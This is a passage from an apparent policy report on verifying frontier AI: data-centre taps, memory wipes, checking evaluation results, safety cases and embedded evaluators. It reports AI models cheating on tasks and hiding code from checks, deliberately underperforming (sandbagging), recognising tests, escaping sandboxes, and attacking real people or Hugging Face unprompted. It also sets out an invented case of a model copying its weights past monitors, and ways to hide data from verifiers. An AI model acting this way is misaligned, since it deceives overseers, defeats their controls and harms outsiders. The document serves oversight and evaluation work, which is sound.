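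To wipe a server's memory, the verifier has the server fill it with random-looking data and then asks for pieces of the data at unpredictable moments. The server can answer quickly only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. The owner then reloads the approved model. Clymer points out that the wipe must cover more than 99.99% of memory, since a small model of one gigabyte takes up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips. Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole unit would take tens of minutes for its working memory and hours for its disks.

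The six-layer framework is a plan for combining such methods. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts: confirming that declared work happened as claimed, testing the declared models, accounting for all the capacity of known data centres, and making sure that there are no hidden ones. The MIRI system is built for the first part, could run the tests in its sealed room, and would help to account for capacity. It cannot help to rule out hidden data centres, which still requires chip counts and intelligence work.

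### What it would cost, and what is unsolved

Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The taps themselves look affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost under 0.01% of the centre's total cost, and optical taps on the fast internal links roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $4 billion data centre, that is less than $400,000 at the edge and $8 million to $60 million inside. These estimates exclude the sealed room, the guards and the shielding against radio and power-line signals. The basic equipment is already on the market. Germany's main stock exchange, for instance, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

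The estimate for the edge assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the customers' requests and answers, but nobody has checked this in a working AI data centre. Nobody knows how much of the outgoing traffic a verifier could fully explain from the incoming traffic. This is the most important question in Cankaya's draft, because a cheat could hide information in the unexplained traffic.

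Other questions concern the equipment. The design needs a device that rewrites outgoing traffic to remove hidden signals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* specifies one, called the Secure Gateway Device, but engineers still need to build its system of mutual checks and test it against attacks. The most advanced such device that Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammable switch, but a treaty would probably require one with its logic fixed in hardware. Engineers have yet to show that they can split the light on the fastest links without weakening the signal too much. Nobody has worked out how to install and power the taps and the sealed room without giving one side a chance to tamper, or how a tap should raise the alarm when its processors produce different results.

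Besides the engineering questions, the parties have to decide how much evasion would matter, how much accidental leakage the prover will accept and where the verifier's equipment should be. They also need to know whether an AI inspector can resist text written to mislead it. Cankaya asks readers whether identifying every forward pass is too ambitious.

### Two pilots

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two attempts to find out what works on real machines. Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which is the closest thing so far to a trial of the MIRI approach. The firm also has projects on hashing network packets, power analysis and memory wipes.

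The other pilot, from the start-up Lucid Computing, focuses more on attacks. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for everyday work. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The project combines confidential computing with power and network measurements, and does not copy or keep the full traffic. The first version will therefore test a different design from Cankaya's, though Lucid plans to add recomputation.

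The institute's own specialists will attack the system, following a test plan that Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if they are bad. To pass, the system must estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%, and detect moved chips and traffic above the approved limits. Lucid must also repair every serious flaw that the attackers find. Lucid acknowledges that this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The system covers sixteen chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody has solved the problem of scaling up to 100,000.

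Neither announcement contains any results. If Lucid's 18 months began in the summer of 2026, the project will end around the start of 2028.

### Months or years?

Cankaya says that installation should take weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make. This is a design requirement, not a forecast based on a trial, and some parts would take longer. Taps for copper cables, for example, would need at least a year before manufacturing could start, according to Cankaya's study of network taps.

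The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose team led the report by Harack and colleagues, thinks that a scalable system for extremely sensitive work may take "a few years of intense effort". In a survey of the field cited by Lucid Computing, Amodo reports good progress on the algorithms but rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as all "not on track". At the time of the survey, nobody had begun attacking a recomputation system to look for weaknesses.

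Clymer has been on both sides. After about a week's research, Clymer called it an open question whether governments could fit effective checks at short notice. Cruder steps, such as unplugging the fast cables between racks or capping data rates, could be in place securely within a year. But they might hardly slow reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than other training. Clymer wanted at least one of three stronger measures:

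- an account of more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory
- memory wipes every few minutes
- recomputation that leaves less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden data

Clymer later added a note to the article saying that these measures are probably feasible at short notice and that some would have prototypes within months.

The note gives no test results, and the published figures fall well short of those thresholds. Lucid's power figures, with a 10% error, are too imprecise to account for 95% of the computation. Wipes take tens of minutes, which is too long to run them every few minutes. Clymer estimated that prototypes left 1% of traffic open, a hundred times too much. Bit-exact recomputation is the most promising way to close that gap. Clymer also warns that all these limits could fail if AI systems begin to invent new training methods quickly.

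Much of the disagreement is about what counts as ready. A few taps at the edge of a data centre could plausibly be running within months. A system that a government could safely rely on against another government needs a sealed room, guards, shielding and a long period in which experts try to break it, so the Oxford estimate of a few years is more believable for such a system.

The verifier can start before everything is built, because the MIRI design allows evidence to be judged long after the taps capture it. Two governments could install edge taps first, store the hashes and build the sealed room later. The owner would have to keep the traffic that matches the hashes until then, and the taps would have to be sound from the first day, because no later check can recover traffic that bypassed them.

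## Checking reported evaluation results

Even a complete record of a data centre's work would show only which models ran there. A regulator who wants to know how a model behaves has to rely on evaluations, which the developer usually runs itself. To check a reported score, a verifier first confirms that the tested model is the one the developer will deploy, since rerunning tests on the wrong model would be useless. It then obtains the test conditions and reruns a sample of the tests. Finally, it tries to get better performance from the model than the developer did, adds private tests and looks for results that the developer left out.

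### Is it the same model?

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved customers and Claude Fable 5.2, which has stricter filters, for everyone else. Both are built on the same model. When Fable's filters block a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An evaluator who tests Fable on hacking tasks might therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 for much of the test.

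The tested version may also differ from the released one. METR tested this model before release under the name "Model 3 Early". thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Its results therefore give a cautious upper limit on the released model's ability. They are a poor guide to how the released model behaves, because later training can change behavior without changing ability.

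Evaluation reports sometimes mislabel the model tested or don't specify which version it was. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 did not make clear which GPT-5 model it meant. Lucas Sato of METR later confirmed that it was gpt-5-thinking and agreed that the report should have specified this. In June 2026, two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable.

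A hash shows which weights the evaluator tested. The verifier also has to identify the rest of the tested system, including the filters, the tools, the developer's standing instructions and any compression of the weights. After release, the verifier can send the same prompts to the public service and, if the developer shares its random seeds, compare the answers token by token as in the previous section.

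### Conditions, scoring and reruns

The wording of a test can greatly change its result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in simulated networks whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders unrelated to its task. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the behaviour fell substantially when the researchers told the model that anything not listed was out of scope.

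Reported results can also depend heavily on scoring rules. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a result of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

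A percentage also depends on which runs it counts. In another AISI experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. A regulator worried about what a model could do if it tried to escape should use the 45%, and one asking what this model does when told to escape should use the 16%.

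Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, so the verifier should ask for the exact prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and reasoning, treatment of refusals and cheating, and full transcripts.

With the conditions settled, the verifier can rerun a random sample. Models choose their words partly by chance, so an honest rerun will not match exactly. For a pass-or-fail test with n independent trials and a true rate p, the standard error is

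SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which is roughly how far chance typically moves the measured rate from the true one. Suppose a developer reports 60%, based on a very large number of runs, and the verifier gets 52% on 100 tasks. The standard error is 4.9 points, so bad luck could explain the shortfall. The same 52% on 400 tasks would be more than three standard errors too low, and the developer would have some explaining to do.

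### 3.1% against 3.3%

Readers can easily over-interpret a small gap between evaluation results. For its November figures, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. That gap alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2, the newer model, is better behaved.

The standard error of a difference between two models is

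SE = √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

With an assumed 1,000 scenarios for each model, the standard error is 0.8 points, four times the 0.2-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reports that the test actually had more than 1,800 scenarios. If both models went through 1,800, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, still three times the gap. Mythos 5.2 would then have broken out in about 56 scenarios and Opus 5.5 in about 59. Each model would need about 60,000 scenarios for a 0.2-point gap to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors.

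Giving both models the same scenarios makes the comparison more precise, because the verifier can ignore the scenarios where they behaved alike. Suppose both models broke out in the same 50 scenarios, only Mythos did in six others, and only Opus did in another nine. If the models were equally likely to break out, those 15 scenarios would split at least this unevenly 61% of the time.

The older Mythos 5 broke out in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer model. The gap is about 30 standard errors, too large to plausibly be chance. It isn't possible to tell from these rates whether the newer model is better behaved or better at recognising tests.

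### What a clean record proves

Often the reported result is zero failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same arithmetic as for sampling chips. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures that would allow in a million uses |
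|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. For a service that handles millions of requests a day, even the failure rate in the third row could be alarming if a failure meant helping someone with a weapon.

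The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Developers often run the same scenario many times, and a model that passes once will probably pass again. With m repeats of each scenario, the effective number of trials is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is 0 if repeats of a scenario are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Take 3,000 clean trials made up of 100 scenarios run 30 times each. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth only about 194 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. The verifier should therefore ask for the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs.

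The formula also assumes that the test scenarios resemble the situations the model will encounter in use. If they don't, running more trials won't fix the problem.

### Trying harder than the developer

A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous ability has little reason to test how much its model can do. The verifier has a reason to, and the least expensive method is to allow more attempts. The invented claim about break-ins allowed ten attempts at each of 40 networks and at most two successes. If the model had a 0.3% chance at each attempt on every network, it would typically break into one of the 40 and pass. With a hundred attempts at each network, which an attacker with a modest budget can afford, it would break into about ten.

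Better tools, longer running times, retraining, and removing the safeguards can also raise the score. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's unedited reasoning, and a setup guide for OpenAI's coding software. Without these, an evaluator might have attributed the limits of its own test setup to the model.

### Private tests and missing results

Public test questions tend to leak into training data, so the verifier needs some that the developer has never seen. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the developer's. Keeping a test private is hard. If the evaluator sends it through the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read it. The model being tested can also expose private material. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set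 of checks.

Impossible tasks make good private tests because any success must involve cheating. AISI discovered this when it accidentally made a hacking test unsolvable. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated checker may miss some cases.

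Missing results are harder to find than wrong ones. A developer whose model fails 3.1% of the time could run 20 fresh sets of 1,800 scenarios and publish only the best set. Chance alone would typically bring the published failure rate down to about 2.3%. A verifier who reran only that set would find nothing falsified, since each of its transcripts would be genuine.

Evaluations use chip time, so they show up in the job schedules that a verifier of training compute already collects. If the schedule lists 20 evaluation runs and the system card reports one, the verifier can ask for the results of the other 19. It can also compare the card with the previous model's and ask why a test is missing. The best protection against selective reporting is for the developer to give the verifier a hashed list of planned tests before running any of them.

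### When the model recognises the test

A model that is aware it is being evaluated may behave differently in a test than in use. AISI found that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网 reports. The finding comes from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

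AISI ran a version of the model before its release and counted the episodes in which the question came up. 凤凰网 does not give the number of episodes, but even with only 50, the true rate would very probably be above 85%. The question therefore came up routinely in that test.

The 96% figure does not show that the model concluded it was in a test or acted differently as a result. It also does not show how often the model wonders about being tested when it does ordinary work. If Mythos 5.2 also wondered about it in 96% of real tasks, its test behaviour might represent its real behaviour quite well. The risk depends on the difference between the two rates, and a test can measure only the rate in tests.

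A clean record is still much weaker evidence when a model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in a test, and otherwise fails at some unknown rate. Only the 4% of episodes in which it doesn't consider this reveal anything about that rate, so showing that the rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 75,000 clean trials instead of 2,995. Even this assumes the evaluator can tell which episodes those are. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can reason that much without writing it down could also suspect a test and leave no written sign of it.

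Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicions of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. AISI and Anthropic had also disagreed in October about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. Either one would produce the same fall in a test score for misbehaviour.

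A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. A verifier should therefore take a failure seriously whatever the model believed, and give a pass less weight if the model may have recognised the test.

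Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the equivalent problem for tests of ability. AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models could sandbag when prompted but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Less than a year later, OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging, though Financial Express adds that OpenAI does not think the model routinely deceives users.

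A sandbagging model's low score looks like any other low score, so evaluators need another kind of evidence. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning reflecting what the model is doing. GPT-6 Astra can alter its written reasoning on instruction far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol could, so the same kind of review would be weaker evidence today.

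Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suggests measuring a model's ability to evade detection before deciding how much to trust its test results. This includes its ability to notice oversight, act covertly and control what its reasoning reveals. Passing a safety test is decent evidence of alignment if the model is poor at all of these, but a badly misaligned model that is good at them might also pass. A model could recognise these measurements as tests too and hide its abilities, but a high score would still be a clear warning, since a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

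### How long outside evaluators have had

All these checks take time, and outside evaluators have often had little of it. The table combines METR's accounts of its own access with The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

| Model | Evaluator | Access before release | Version tested | What the evaluator could not check or settle |
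|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week | An earlier checkpoint | Ran only a preliminary set of tests |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks | gpt-5-thinking | Did not assess alignment, misuse or effects on society |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | METR | A limited window in March | An early version | No precise score above 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Length not stated | The final checkpoint | No robust score; could not tell whether models were learning to evade monitoring |
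| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None | None | Everything |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September 2026) | AISI | Reportedly none | None | Everything |

Access has not improved steadily. METR had four times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5, but in September 2026, for the first time, Anthropic did not let AISI test one of its models before release. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House reportedly asked the companies behind the three models released later that month to let US authorities test them first, though AISI still tested one of them, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

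Computing is seldom the bottleneck. If each of 2,995 trials takes an hour, five machines can finish them in under four weeks. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the results takes about 500 hours, or slightly over four weeks for three full-time staff. An evaluator with only one week has to test much less or use software for nearly all the reading.

METR had too few hard tasks to measure Mythos Preview well, so more time would not have helped much. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of 45% on such tasks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and described measurements in that range as unstable. AISI likewise cautions that its sabotage tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

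According to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt. METR took some comfort from this because OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had only learned to hide its misbehaviour better. Ordinary pre-release tests cannot settle whether it had, because the answer depends on what happened during training and how well the company's monitoring works. An evaluator would need deep access to internal systems to find out.

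METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The staff did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For GPT-5, METR's redactions covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato says the redactions did not affect the conclusions, but readers cannot judge the reasoning themselves without the extracts.

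Evaluators can get longer access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied research speed at Anthropic using internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. The study was not tied to a release date.

### Signing the result

Someone outside the company still has to trust whoever publishes the score. Cryptographic attestation, a signed statement issued by a chip in confidential computing, can replace part of that trust. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applies it to test scores. The developer's encrypted weights and the auditor's encrypted test go into an enclave, a sealed part of the machine. The enclave runs the test and hashes the model, the test program and the questions. It then signs a statement linking those hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

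The signature proves that this model produced this score on this test. A customer can later receive a similar signed statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the audited model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion parameters on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics chip (GPU). At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processor without it and 48 times as much as the GPU. The lower figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. Generating 2,995 answers of 500 tokens each would take more than nine days and cost $87 in one enclave, against about two hours and $2 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues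 expect GPUs with secure modes to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but the largest models don't fit on one GPU, and the secure mode did not yet work across several.

Compression raises the identity problem again, because the enclave can prove that a small model is a compressed copy of a larger one but not that the two behave alike. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the full model scored 58.9%. With 500 questions each, that gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Compression may not be the only cause, though, because the two runs also differed in how much text the model could handle at once.

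The parties must also trust the hardware maker, here Amazon. They can repeat the test on several makers' hardware and believe the result from whichever they trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the questions. South and colleagues' 2024 method, zkML, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted chip. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower.

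The enclave produces a valid signature for the score even if the test is bad, for example because the questions are too easy, the simulated networks look nothing like a real company's, or the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. The signature also cannot reveal tests that the developer ran elsewhere and did not report. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions before the enclave starts, so the quality of the test depends entirely on their judgement.

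## Checking safety claims that tests cannot settle

Nobody can directly test the claim "this model will not cause a catastrophe". An evaluator can't stage a real catastrophe, and a simulated one proves little if the model detects the simulation. By the arithmetic in the previous section, showing that a model causes fewer than one catastrophe in ten million tasks would take about 30 million trials without a catastrophe, and even that rate would be far too high for a widely used model.

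Much of the danger also depends on things other than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. Testing the finished model does not assess these procedures. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from deeper access, but METR's difficulty judging GPT-5.6 Sol from outside supports Apollo's argument.

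### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The writer breaks an untestable claim into smaller ones that people can examine, and explains why the original claim would be true if all the smaller ones were.

Suppose a developer wants to use its model, M, as a coding agent on its internal systems from 1 January to 31 March 2027. One catastrophe to rule out is that M copies its own weights to an outside machine, where the company can't switch it off.

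| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: M will not copy its weights out of the company during these 90 days | The three claims below | It covers only one kind of catastrophe |
| M will not try | 2,995 clean trials; a review of what training rewarded | M may have recognised the trials |
| If M tries, staff will catch the first attempt and shut it down | The monitor caught all 150 attempts that testers staged | M may do something the testers didn't think of |
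| If nobody notices, the network is too slow | The weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and a limiter lets out 5 a day, so copying takes 200 days | There may be another way out |

The weights escape only if all three supporting claims fail. The developer puts the chance that M tries at 10%, the chance that a first attempt gets past the monitor at 2%, and the chance of a faster way out at 5%. The product is one in 10,000. The 2% comes from the staged attempts. The monitor caught all 150 in a row, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3 ÷ 150. The other two figures are judgements.

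The claim that M will not try is the weakest part of the case. The clean trials do not rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100 attempts if M carries out 100,000 tasks in the 90 days. Even that figure assumes M behaved in the trials as it would at work. The review of M's training gives the claim some support, but the developer would be wise to write the rest of the case as if M might try.

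### How a reviewer attacks it

The limiter is the easiest target. The 200-day figure holds only if M copies its weights at full size. If M first compressed them from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, they would fill 250 gigabytes and take 50 days to copy out. The developer can fix this by lowering the limit to 2 gigabytes a day, which raises the time to 125 days.

The multiplication is harder to fix, because it is valid only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. M is a coding agent, so it may have worked on the monitor or the network settings. A model that can hide its intentions through 2,995 trials is also unusually likely to fool a monitor. If M tries, a sceptical reviewer might give each of the other two safeguards a 50% chance of failing. The total risk is then one in 40, or 250 times the developer's figure.

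A reviewer should also ask what the case leaves out. M could talk an employee into carrying a disk out of the building. It could also do serious damage without leaving, for example by sabotaging the company's safety research, and the top claim would still be true.

People who already believe a system is safe are prone to miss dangers when they write its safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

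METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written risk arguments. For a 2025 pilot, it used public evidence, such as capability scores and the behaviour of deployed models, along with internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The public evidence included trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Such trials are a good way to challenge the claim "M will not try", because if the developer's tests miss a model trained to misbehave, a clean result for M is very weak evidence for that claim.

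The reviewers of Anthropic's February 2026 report received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended outside review to Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can't see the evidence themselves, but they can learn from METR whether the missing parts matter.

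### What a formal proof can add

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Engineers could prove, for example, that the limiter's software never releases more than 2 gigabytes in a day. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a thousand successful tests, but it would hold only if the hardware works as assumed and all traffic goes through the limiter. It also would not show that 2 gigabytes is the right limit. Engineers could have proved that the software enforced the original limit of 5 gigabytes, and the compressed weights could still have got out.

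The main obstacle to proving safety claims about the model itself is specifying them. Nobody knows how to write "M will not try to escape" as a mathematical property of several hundred billion numbers, so even a perfect theorem prover would have no statement to prove. Researchers can prove narrower properties of small networks, for example that tiny changes to an image will not change how the network labels it. Proof is therefore most useful for the ordinary software around the model. If a developer can prove more about that software, its safety case depends less on what M would try to do.

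### Outsiders inside the company

A reviewer working from a written case depends on the company to hand over the right documents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, committed Anthropic to providing this access, and asked governments to require it of other companies.

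One reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. On 12 September, Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November. The table draws on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

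| Arrangement | Length | Access and scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Continuing; six people | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Risks, incidents and practices; no veto, but narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months; six people | Models, training data and monitors for testing four agreed claims about subversion | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
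| OpenAI and METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring still under discussion | Findings, with details not stated |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a handful of models | Released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | General lessons; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

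Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's, mostly because METR can investigate whatever a problem turns out to involve. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, apart from the restricted categories, employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. None of the OpenAI pilots is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out, although Amodei's proposal put that task first.

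But only METR has these terms at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest of the company's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic may redact only in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI may remove some of the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish anything about it. The public will therefore learn least about models in internal use, which are also the ones that ordinary pre-release tests miss. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

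OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods". Anthropic's terms, as NDTV describes them, include no such period. Delay makes sense for a security hole, since early publication would help attackers, but much less for a finding that a model is deceptive, because the company could release the model before anyone outside heard about it.

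### A pilot in dispute

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is close to a real version of the invented safety case. It lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Subversion here means that a model undermines the alignment of, or the controls on, itself or its successors.

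In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

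If Meinke is right, the restriction weakens some of the four answers much more than others. One reinforcement learning run can show what that run rewarded, but not what other models learned or what they did during months of internal use. The AI safety group Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would at least be an honest result, and OpenAI couldn't present it as a clean one because Apollo has the right to explain its limits.

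Staffing limits the evaluators too. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security vendor that stands to gain from demand for such work, who says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Six people reading full time for four months, at ten minutes per transcript, would get through about 23,000 transcripts, and a large training run produces far more. Evaluators therefore have AI do much of the reading. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, and that their report acknowledged that the AI agents they relied on had much worse judgement than people. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

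Even short visits can be useful. METR's October 2026 review, carried out with Redwood Research, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the review and said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards. The company received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The November terms for Apollo improve on the terms of this review, which gave the reviewers no right to disclose the redactions independently.

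### The White House accord

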